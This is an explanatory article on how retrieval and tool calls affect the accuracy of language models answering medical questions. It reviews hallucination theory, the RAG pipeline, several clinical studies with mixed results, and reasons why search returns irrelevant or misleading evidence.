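# Retrieval and external tools as safeguards for language models in medicine and law, and their limits

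## What do retrieval and tools add to a language model?

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, called parameters. The model relies on these for everything it can state without looking anything up, which researchers call its parametric knowledge. This knowledge covers much of what is in a medical textbook, but nobody can read it as they could the textbook. Developers commonly use retrieval and tools to address its weaknesses. Retrieval finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Tools let the model pass part of the work to an outside program, such as a calculator or a drug database.

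Retrieval and tools matter most where mistakes can do serious harm. A doctor who copies a wrong dose from a language model into a prescription may injure a patient, and a lawyer who cites a case that does not exist misleads a court. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use language models. Professionals also tend to ask about things they are unsure of, so they are less likely to notice a mistake in a fluent answer.

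### Why parametric knowledge fails

A hallucination is a false statement presented as fact, or a false claim that a source supports a statement. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

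Their explanation starts from the fact that birthdays follow no pattern. Nothing about a person lets anyone work out the date, so a model can get it right reliably only if the date appeared in its training text. Some dates will have been missing from that text, and a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many: count the facts that appear exactly once. If one-off facts are common, many more of the same kind probably never appeared at all. From this Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on the error rate of a model fresh from its first stage of training, for questions whose answers are arbitrary in this way:

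$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the share of training examples that state a one-off fact, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers any question allows (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from real frequencies, and ordinary training keeps it small. With a billion examples, the two middle terms are each about half a percentage point. So if a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. The limit holds with a probability of at least 99% and assumes error-free training text, which is generous. Medicine has many facts that behave somewhat like birthdays. Thousands of documents give the usual dose of a common painkiller, but the dose adjustment of a rare drug for a child with kidney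 failure may appear in only one or two.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Medical knowledge also changes, while a model's parameters stay fixed after training. Cochrane, an organisation that pools the evidence on medical questions, revises its verdicts as new trials come in. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models, released between August 2023 and January 2025, on 512 questions where Cochrane's verdict had changed. In 2011, for instance, Cochrane's reviewers had too little evidence to judge whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help, though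 perhaps only a little. The models had to choose from memory among "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Depending on the model, between 32% and 41% of the answers gave the old verdict.

That figure needs care because random guessing among three verdicts would match the old one a third of the time. The models' explanations are better evidence of outdated memory, since many referred to reviews a decade old. Vladika and colleagues also searched OLMo 2's published training text and found that older reviews appear in it more often, having had longer to spread across the web. Training a model later adds newer reviews but does not by itself remove that imbalance.

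Finally, nobody can trace a parametric answer to its source. Most developers do not fully disclose their training data, and GPT-4o, one of the eight models, mostly wrote phrases like "studies have shown" without naming a study. Even a named study would not reliably show where the answer came from, because the model generates references the same way it generates other text. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong.

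### The retrieval pipeline

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model text to read before it answers. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) reviews 70 studies and describes a basic procedure of indexing, retrieval and generation. To follow this procedure in smaller steps, suppose a doctor asks which antibiotic suits a simple bladder infection in a 68-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting.

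The builders of the system first choose a corpus, the collection of documents it can search. For this question, they might include treatment guidelines and a reference work on drug interactions. A legal system would hold statutes and court decisions. This choice limits every later step, because the system can't retrieve a document that isn't in the corpus.

Next, a program splits the documents into passages, because a hundred-page guideline may contain only two paragraphs relevant to a given question. A second model, called an encoder, turns each passage into an embedding, which is a list of often hundreds of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores these lists in an index before anyone asks a question.

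When the doctor's question arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding too, and the system looks for the passages whose embeddings lie closest. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question embedding q and a passage embedding d,

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products, which gives their inner product. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their directions count. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. For example, if embeddings had just two numbers, a question at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against a passage on antibiotics and warfarin at (0.8, 0.6), and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 against a passage on ankle sprains at (0.8, −0.6). The score measures similarity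 of topic and wording, not whether a passage is true, current or applicable to the patient.

The system adds the text of the k best passages, with k commonly around 5 or 10, to the model's input alongside the question. The model then generates an answer one token at a time, as usual. The passages make some continuations far more likely, but the model can still draw on its parameters or misread them.

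The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and ranked them by inner product, without dividing by the lengths. (The two rankings agree when all embeddings have the same length.) Their system did not put all the passages into one input, as the basic method now does. In one version it worked out the probability of an answer separately with each retrieved passage, then added up the results, weighted by how well each passage matched the question:

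$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

where x is the question, y the answer and z a passage. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the answering model together. Builders today can often skip this and connect parts that already exist. In one system that Amugongo and colleagues describe, Ge and colleagues used a ready-made OpenAI encoder to index guidelines on liver disease and left the answering to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

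In an early test on a standard set of factual questions, a retrieval system built by Lewis and colleagues matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the best model without retrieval. Their answering model had 400 million parameters, and the other model had 11 billion. They also listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018 and asked the system who held each one. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly using Wikipedia from 2016, and 68% of the 2018 leaders using Wikipedia from 2018. When the leaders and the Wikipedia version came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. Replacing the corpus updated the answers without further training, which is what a hospital wants when a guideline changes.

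The system still drew on knowledge stored in its parameters. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, it produced that answer 11.8% of the time. This helps accuracy, but readers cannot count on tracing every answer to a document, because they cannot tell from the text alone which statements came from the passages.

### Tool calls

A tool call is a model's structured request to run an outside program, whose result goes back to the model. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, uses the weather as its example. The developer lists a weather tool that requires a location. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model outputs the tool's name with "Paris" filled in. The developer's software runs the lookup and adds the result, 25 degrees, to the model's input for the final reply. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only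 writes the request and never runs anything itself. A clinical tool call might send a patient's age, sex, weight and blood creatinine to a calculator that estimates how well the kidneys clear drugs.

Retrieval supplies text that the model must interpret, whereas a calculator or database supplies a result that has largely been interpreted already by whoever wrote the formula or filled in the record. Tools can therefore prevent some errors that retrieval probably can't. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials. A document is unlikely to help with that, but a one-line program counts the letters correctly every time. A tool can still give a wrong result if its input is wrong. For a 68-year-old woman who weighs 60 kilograms and has a creatinine of 1.4 milligrams per decilitre, Cockcroft-Gault, a common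 formula for kidney function, gives about 36 millilitres per minute. If her weight is entered in pounds by mistake, the arithmetic is still correct but the result is 80, which could lead a doctor to choose a full dose when she needs a reduced one.

Retrieval and tools now overlap, because search is often itself a tool. In the pipeline above, retrieval runs once for every question, but a model with a search tool can choose its own search terms, read the results and search again. Anthropic offers web search and code execution tools that run on its own servers, and the model determines whether another search is needed. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search the web automatically on all free and paid plans and for people who have not signed in, and its results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

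In 2023 a researcher could compare a specialised product that used retrieval with a general-purpose model that didn't, and attribute the gap to retrieval. Today both may well search, so a medical or legal product needs a better corpus, better ranking or better checks to be worth using. The underlying model also matters. In 2025 OpenAI published a chart for GPT-5 that compares four models on real ChatGPT traffic, all with browsing enabled. Of the claims made by gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% were incorrect, compared with 9.6% for gpt-5-main and 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but error rates that differ nearly threefold among models that could all browse are hard to reconcile with the claim, advertised by some sellers of legal research products, that retrieval eliminates hallucination.

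### What "reliable" can mean

People who call such a system reliable may mean any of five properties. Correctness is whether a statement is true. Groundedness is whether the cited source supports the statement. Completeness is whether the answer contains everything it should. Potential for harm is how someone could be harmed, and how badly, if a professional followed the answer as written. Appropriate abstention means declining to answer when the evidence or the model's knowledge is insufficient, and answering when it is sufficient.

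A system might answer the doctor's question with "Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole twice a day for three days is a standard treatment for a simple bladder infection," and link to a guideline passage that recommends exactly this. The answer is correct and grounded, but incomplete. It omits that this antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin, which can cause serious bleeding, so a doctor who followed it could do severe harm.

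Small changes to the case would change the verdicts. If the link led to a passage about pneumonia, the sentence would still be true but no longer grounded. If the doctor had not mentioned what else the patient takes, the better reply would leave the choice of drug until the model had a list of her medicines. An answer can also be faithful to its source and still be wrong. A system that retrieved Cochrane's 2011 review on children's urinary infections and reported it accurately would give a conclusion that Cochrane has since abandoned.

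The missing warning is an error of omission, whereas saying or doing something wrong is an error of commission. Tests that check only what a model wrote will miss omissions, which appear to be the larger part of the danger. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate thousands of possible actions in real consultation cases, then checked which of them 20 language models and four clinical search products recommended. Depending on the system, following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of six models with a preregistered analysis plan, found a similar pattern. Average harm scores for omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across the models, while no model averaged above 0.61 for commission. Anthropic's model Opus assigned these scores although it was one of the six, and it received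 the lowest score for omission harm, so the exact values and the ranking of the models are less reliable than the general gap between omission and commission.

Researchers measure these properties unevenly. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 157 health-care studies, found that 26.1% checked whether the retrieved evidence supported the answers, 28.7% formally assessed safety, and 29.9% examined the quality of the search separately from the final answer. A study that reports that retrieval "improved accuracy" therefore often does not answer most of the five questions.

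Abstention is the hardest of the five to score, because a system that always declines never states a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a question-answering system free of hallucination from a fixed database and a calculator, with "I don't know" as the reply to everything else. It would be of little use in a clinic. Their proposal is to announce a confidence threshold t with each test question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know". A model whose chance of being right is p then expects to score

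$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90% a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing stops paying. Retrieval does not remove the need for such a rule: when a search comes back with nothing useful, a test that ignores the cost of errors still rewards a guess. Nor is it obvious where t should lie in medicine, since silence can injure a patient too, and a threshold that suits a question about a rare drug's dose might be far too strict for advice on whether to go to hospital tonight.

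## Does retrieval make medical answers more accurate?

The most direct test asks the same model the same questions with and without retrieved passages in its input. Researchers have run this comparison many times in medicine. On average retrieval helps a little, but in some trials it removed nearly every dangerous error, and in others the answers got slightly worse.

### Early results and a pooled estimate

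Early comparisons relied heavily on multiple-choice exams, which a program can mark. Xiong and colleagues published a large benchmark of this kind, MIRAGE, in 2024. Kim, Sohn and colleagues cite it in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) as part of a literature with mixed results. They object that a score for the final answer shows little about which step of the pipeline failed.

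Some of the early gains were large. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety* (2025) describes 2024 tests of a system called Med-RISE on 800 medical questions. Med-RISE raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 47.6% to 63.9% and GPT-4's from 67.9% to 80.8%. But besides retrieving information, the system rewrites the question, summarises what it finds and checks the draft answer claim by claim, so these figures don't show how much retrieval contributed.

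For an overall figure, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, cite a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It puts the odds ratio at 1.35 in favour of retrieval, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.53. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this does not mean 35% more right answers. If a model is right with probability p without retrieval, the estimate implies that with retrieval it is right with probability

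$$p' = \frac{1.35\,p}{1 - p + 1.35\,p}$$

With retrieval, a model that scores 60% would rise to about 67%, with a confidence interval of roughly 64% to 70%. A model that scores 90% would reach only about 92%. The conversion is rough because the pooled studies covered different clinical tasks. Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* that the benefit varied considerably across clinical domains.

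Checking only one measure can also mislead, because retrieval can improve an answer's references while making the answer less accurate. In *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, Gilson, Ai and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to answer 100 questions from the public about eye problems, with and without a search of about 70,000 ophthalmology documents. The search cut the share of references that did not exist from 45.3% to 18.8%. Ten doctors and medical students then rated the answers to 30 of the questions, without knowing which answers had used the search. On a five-point scale, the average score for how well the evidence supported the answer rose from 1.85 without the search to 2.49 with it, but the average score for accuracy fell from 3.52 to 3.23.

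### A clear gain and a doubtful loss

Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, tested retrieval on questions about iodinated contrast media, where errors can directly injure patients. These liquids make blood vessels and organs show up on a CT scan, but they carry risks for patients with kidney disease, thyroid disease or allergies. The researchers wrote 100 fictional requests for advice with the help of two language models, and two radiologists revised them. Llama 3.2 11B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, answered each request with and without retrieval.

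Without knowing which system had written each answer, a radiologist checked for hallucinations, defined as clinical errors that could change how a patient is treated, including omissions such as a missing contraindication. Eight of the 100 answers contained such an error without retrieval, and none did with it. For a three-year-old weighing 15 kilograms, the model gave a total dose of 5 to 10 millilitres without retrieval. With retrieval, it calculated a total dose of 22.5 to 30 millilitres from the child's weight.

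The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.012), though zero errors in 100 answers is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The conditions were also very favourable to retrieval. The corpus had only 66 passages, all on contrast media. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had drafted them as questions and answers, and two radiologists had corrected them. The passages and the test requests followed the same American and European guidelines. Three commercial models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, made no such errors without retrieval, and the radiologist ranked all three above Llama with retrieval on average. The result therefore matters more for hospitals that have to keep patient data on their own machines, since those that can send questions to an outside company might gain more from a better model than from a search system.

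The standard example of the opposite result is a study by Rewthamrongsris and colleagues. It covered the antibiotics that some patients need before dental work to prevent infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. They split the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline into 117 passages for retrieval and gave ten models 28 true-or-false questions about it. They had scores without retrieval for three of the models from an earlier study. GPT-4o scored 78.6% both times, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with retrieval.

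Neither fall was statistically significant, though other researchers cite them as evidence that retrieval reduces accuracy. The test had 28 questions, so each was worth 3.6 percentage points, and all five runs used the same questions. When the trial's researchers added "You are an experienced dentist" to the input, Gemini's score rose with retrieval and only Claude's fell, again without significance. Mourão and Juliasse (2026) reasonably conclude in their letter *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* that such a trial measures the model, instructions and search settings together.

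The scoring method may also have affected the results. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues counted expressions of uncertainty and refusals as wrong answers, so a model lost the point when it correctly said that the passages did not settle a question, even though that might have been the right reply in a clinic. This may help explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no earlier score for comparison, got only 42.1% with retrieval, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

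The trial showed no benefit from retrieval, even though the guideline contained the answer to every question. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues suggest two reasons. Large models' training data probably included this well-known guideline, so the retrieved passages added little new information. The guideline also presents its most important advice in tables, which may be hard to retrieve as text.

### Eighteen experts follow the evidence through the pipeline

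Kim and colleagues examined more than final scores. They took 100 questions that patients had sent to doctors on an online platform and 100 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, which describe a patient's history and symptoms at length. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, answered all 200 questions with and without retrieval, for a total of 800 answers.

The corpus combined 23.9 million articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, with Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, 18 textbooks and StatPearls, an educational reference for clinicians. MedCPT, a search model built for biomedical text, picked the 16 best passages for each question. Kim and colleagues chose MedCPT because it was the most common retriever in the 29 medical papers they surveyed, so their system resembles what others build.

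Each question came with a reference answer broken down into must-have statements, the facts that a correct answer needs. There were 1,925 of them. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgements in four steps:

- They compared each retrieved passage with each must-have statement for its question (30,800 judgements).
- They matched the references in the answers to the retrieved passages (26,032).
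- They marked each statement in the answers as true or false (15,970).
- They checked whether each answer contained each must-have statement (7,700).

The search did badly. Only 22% of the passages fully or partly supported any must-have statement, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. Together, the passages covered 33% of the must-have statements. The search did worse on the exam cases, where 15% of passages were relevant, than on the patients' questions, where 28% were, probably because the long case descriptions made relevant passages harder to find.

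The models then made poor use of what the search found. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant passages available to it. For Llama, these figures were 43% and 28%. GPT-4o's answers cited an average of 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones.

Retrieval lowered every measure of the answers themselves:

| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
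|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |
| Accuracy on the full set of exam questions | −0.6 | −3.6 |

Without retrieval, 68% of GPT-4o's answers had no factual error, compared with 39.5% of Llama's, so Llama had fewer error-free answers that retrieval could make worse.

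Kim and colleagues also examined where the losses arose. When the search had found a passage supporting a must-have statement and the model cited it, the share of such statements included in answers rose with retrieval, from 68.2% to 71.7% for GPT-4o and from 50.5% to 56.9% for Llama. When the search had found nothing to support a statement, the share fell from 64.2% to 62.1% for GPT-4o and from 51.3% to 44.8% for Llama. The first comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of retrieval, because a model that cites a passage has probably repeated something from it. The second doesn't have this bias, and it is more worrying because Llama, when given 16 passages about other things, left out facts it had included when answering from memory.

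Some of the factual errors are easy to explain. One question gave a patient's level of the hormone prolactin as 28 nanograms per millilitre. GPT-4o called this normal from memory but abnormal with retrieval, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that did not apply to the case. With retrieval, it also gave 400 milligrams as the safest amount of Advil to take at one time. Several of the retrieved studies had used that amount as the standard adult dose, but a standard dose is not necessarily the safest. When a patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models gave the length of the illness from memory but the length of the flu season with retrieval. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character.

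### Filtering passages and rewriting questions

Kim and colleagues tried two fixes. The first was a filter that removes irrelevant passages before the model sees them. Neither model filtered well without training, and GPT-4o recognised only 32% of the relevant passages. After training on 3,200 of the experts' relevance labels, Llama recognised 66%, and 59% of the passages it kept were relevant. The second fix was to have the model answer the question from memory and use that answer as the search query. Even a wrong answer contains the medical terms that a textbook would use. With this method, the share of passages that the filter classed as relevant rose from 13% to 32%.

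They tested the repairs on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Neither repair helped consistently on its own, but together they raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and by up to 8.2 points on MedXpertQA, which has very hard specialist questions. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two sets. It gained nothing on the other three, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval.

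These are the best results among six settings for the number of passages, so a builder who has to choose the setting in advance would probably get somewhat lower scores. Retrieving 32 passages without the repairs also raised Llama's score on MedMCQA from 52.8% to 62.0%, which is most of the 12 points, but it lowered the score on MedQA, drawn from the US licensing exam, from 67.2% to 63.6%. The experts did not rate any answers from the repaired system, so its effect on free-text answers to patients, where Kim and colleagues found the original problems, remains unknown.

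The main study tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, which are now old models. The experts judged the output of only one retriever, although Kim and colleagues tried two others on the exam questions and found neither consistently better. The experts agreed moderately on whether a statement was true (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) and more closely on whether a passage was relevant (0.76). Because the same expert judged all four answers to a question, the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute numbers. Still, the six-point fall in factuality amounts to only 12 answers out of 200, so the findings about the search are more certain than the finding that retrieval made the answers less factual. Even if retrieval had no effect on factuality, that would be disappointing, because people adopt it to make answers more factual.

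### A 2026 comparison with newer models

Vollmer and colleagues ran a similar comparison on more recent models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and got a much better result. They wrote 50 questions about the German guideline on cancer of the mouth and built a search over that one document. Five models answered the questions with and without the five best passages from the search. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the models tested, compared each answer with the guideline, scored its accuracy from 1 to 5, and flagged any claim that was made up or that contradicted the guideline or established knowledge.

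| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Answers with a hallucination, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% → 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% → 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% → 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% → 4% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80), but the gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek could have been due to chance. Hallucinations, however, became rare in all five models.

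The search explains much of the contrast with Kim and colleagues. The five passages it retrieved included 92% of the guideline sections that the researchers had marked as relevant. The researchers had written the questions from the guideline, so it always contained an answer. About a third of the questions were about how strongly the guideline recommends something, which a model can hardly work out from general medical knowledge. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct section without a search, its accuracy reached 4.96 and its hallucinations disappeared. This is close to the best retrieval could do on these questions, and it suggests that much of the remaining error came from the search.

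The reliability of these numbers is less clear. Three surgeons also rated the answers. They were not supposed to know which ones had used retrieval, but when asked to guess, they were right 98.5% of the time, even after a program had removed the citations. Vollmer and colleagues therefore gave less weight to the surgeons' scores. They acknowledge that the automated judge's ratings may also reflect the surgeons' expectations, because they had checked the judge against those same scores. Hallucination counts also depend heavily on the rater. In an earlier round, reviewers had flagged hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, whereas the judge later flagged them in 36%.

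Answers with retrieval were also much shorter, averaging 264 words instead of 484. Shorter answers have less room for errors, but the fall in hallucinations remained after a statistical adjustment for length. It is less clear whether the shorter answers left out anything a surgeon would need, because the accuracy score penalised missing information only when it was in the reference answer, and the judge gave no separate score for completeness.

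### What separates the gains from the losses

How much retrieval helps depends largely on what the model already knows. Joy and Su (2025), in *Federated Knowledge Retrieval Elevates Large Language Model Performance on Biomedical Benchmarks*, asked two models 798 questions about which gene best explains how a drug acts on a disease, with and without facts from a network of about 60 biomedical databases. The smaller model, GPT-4o mini, improved from 51% to 75.8%, and GPT-4o from 69.8% to 78.6%. Retrieval corrected 245 of the smaller model's wrong answers and 119 of the larger one's. The totals imply that it also made about 50 of each model's right answers wrong, so the larger model gained less because it had fewer mistakes to correct.

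How much of the needed information a model lacks seems to predict its gain from retrieval better than its general ability does. In the Med-RISE tests, the two weakest models, Vicuna-13B and ChatGLM-6B, scored little better than guessing on US licensing questions and improved by only 1.5 and 2 points, while GPT-3.5 improved by 23. On a set of questions about eye disease, the same two weak models gained 29 and 21 points. Apparently they could copy a fact from a passage but could not apply one to a long case. Strong models also gain when the questions are obscure enough. Vollmer and colleagues wrote 25 further questions on the mouth cancer guideline, and this time GPT-5 improved by 0.64 points and DeepSeek by 1.24, both more than chance would readily explain.

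Retrieval can supply local knowledge that a model lacks. In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (2025), it raised Gemini 2.5's accuracy on 488 questions from 52.15% to 65.57%. The researchers warn that they knew the questions when they chose the documents, so the result shows only that the right documents can help.

Retrieval should also help with recent knowledge, though there is less direct evidence for this than one might expect. Most exam questions test settled facts that appear many times in training data, so exams are a poor way to measure the benefit of retrieval. The dental trial gives a small example of a benefit that exam scores can miss. In the earlier study, without retrieval, GPT-4o had cited outdated advice from the heart association's 2007 guideline. With the 2021 guideline in the corpus, all ten models correctly identified it as the current version, even though retrieval did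 not improve the overall scores of the three models that could be compared.

A small, curated corpus may also help, but the evidence is mixed. Wada and colleagues used 66 passages and Vollmer and colleagues used one guideline, whereas Kim and colleagues searched tens of millions of documents. But the dental trial also used a single guideline and found no clear gain, and accuracy fell in the ophthalmology trial despite its specialist corpus. A high-quality source does not guarantee a gain either. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues cite a test in which text from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, changed accuracy by −10.3% to +1.9%, depending on the model.

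Trials with small corpora also tend to favour retrieval because the researchers write the questions from the documents that the system will search. When a doctor asks a question, the corpus may not contain the answer. In trials that supply similar past cases, some of the apparent benefit of retrieval may also come from finding near-copies of the test question. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on identifying which part of the brain a patient's seizures came from. Supplying similar past cases with their answers, combined with shuffling the order of the options, raised the scores of six models, but only one gain passed the strictest test. A simple program that copied the answer from the most similar past case scored 55.7 out of 100, and 49.0 once the researchers had stopped cases from the same publication from appearing among both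 the examples and the test questions.

The last condition is whether a question calls for a fact or for reasoning. In the first round of the mouth cancer study, a version of GPT-5 with the guideline scored 4.46 on easy questions, while four models without it scored between 2.42 and 2.81. On hard questions, which needed several parts of the guideline at once, its lead was smaller. It scored 3.54, and the other models scored between 2.54 and 2.98. The surgeons who gave these scores could probably tell which answers had used retrieval, but that would not obviously explain why the lead shrank.

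Other results fit this pattern less well. In Kim and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gained most on MedXpertQA, whose questions call for expert reasoning, though only after filtering and rewriting. In *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026), models wrote the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, which requires weighing several studies together, and they consistently did better with retrieval than from memory. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) tested 25 models, including GPT-5 and o3, with a system that breaks a radiology question into its possible diagnoses and searches for evidence on them. The system consistently raised diagnostic accuracy. Retrieval can evidently support reasoning when the search follows the steps of the problem, which a single search with the raw text of a long case does not do.

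A hospital cannot reliably predict from these conditions how retrieval will affect answers to its own questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that engineers run a small trial before deciding whether to use retrieval, particularly when the model is already strong. A useful trial would take its questions from the hospital's own staff, include some that the corpus cannot answer, and count omissions as well as errors.

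## Why does the search return the wrong evidence?

In Kim and colleagues' tests, most of the passages the search returned were irrelevant to the facts a correct answer needed. A search can fail a doctor in two ways. It may miss a relevant passage in the corpus, usually because other passages rank above it. Or it may return a passage that is on the subject but is a bad source, such as an old guideline, a retracted trial or a web page written to deceive. Better ranking helps with the first problem but does little for the second, and can make it worse by finding bad documents more reliably.

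### Similarity and relevance

Suppose a doctor asks what dose of a certain drug a pregnant woman can take. The corpus contains a general passage on adult doses and a warning that the drug can harm a fetus. To keep the arithmetic short, give each text an embedding of two numbers and length 1, so that cosine similarity is just the inner product. The question is at (0.8, 0.6), the adult-dose passage at (0.6, 0.8) and the pregnancy passage at (1, 0):

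$$\cos(q, d_{\text{adult}}) = 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 \qquad \cos(q, d_{\text{pregnancy}}) = 0.80 + 0 = 0.80$$

The adult-dose passage ranks highest because it shares the drug's name and dosing terms with the question, while the warning may never mention a dose. A system that keeps only the top passage would give the model a dose and no warning. Keeping ten passages helps only if fewer than ten score above the warning's 0.80, and a common drug might have dozens of passages about its adult dose.

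*Factuality and Transparency Are All RAG Needs!* (2025) describes a general weakness of retrieval systems: most have no component that distinguishes text supporting a claim from text on the same subject. One likely reason is how encoders are trained. MedCPT, the retriever that Kim and colleagues used, was trained on records of PubMed searches, which show what searchers tend to open but not whether it answered a clinical question.

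The search also does worse when the question does not name its subject. For *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to help write 3,200 patient cases based on 354 articles from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. Gemini 3.8 Flash then read each case and chose up to five titles from the catalogue. It chose the right article for 97.3% of the cases about treatment, but for only 56.1% of those that asked what the patient might have. In a treatment case the disease is usually known or suspected, whereas a fever and a rash could match dozens of articles. The search did not use embeddings, so this difficulty would remain even with perfect embeddings. Allowing more titles helped little, because the extra articles competed with the right one. Drafting an answer first and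 searching with the draft, as Kim and colleagues did, is a more direct remedy because it adds candidate diagnoses to the query.

### Cut-off passages, negation and abbreviations

Splitting documents into passages can separate a passage from the words needed to use it. "Halve the dose in this group" is useless if the heading that names the group is in another passage. Returning the whole section around each passage can restore that context, but it can also make the answers worse. *Beyond text* (Venkatesh, Sudhakaran and Om Kumar, 2026) tested this approach on 290 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering competition, with a corpus of 1.1 million passages. The answers' overlap with the experts' wording (ROUGE-L, where 1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.262 to 0.221, although the search ranked documents as well as before. The longer sections left room for only four extracts instead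 of eight, and much of the added text was irrelevant to the question.

Splitting documents by meaning seems to work better. Bergamaschi and colleagues used a model to condense each article in advance into sections on diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications. All seven Gemini models they tested followed the guidance more often with these sections than with full articles. A simpler option is to store the document's title and headings with every passage, so that it stays clear who "this group" refers to.

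Negation is harder to fix, because a sentence and its opposite share nearly all their words. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) reports the cosine similarity of short clinical phrases in three embedding models. "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" scored 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97, while "CHF" and "Congestive heart failure" scored 0.20, 0.27 and 0.74. All three models gave the two opposite statements a higher similarity score than the two names for one disease.

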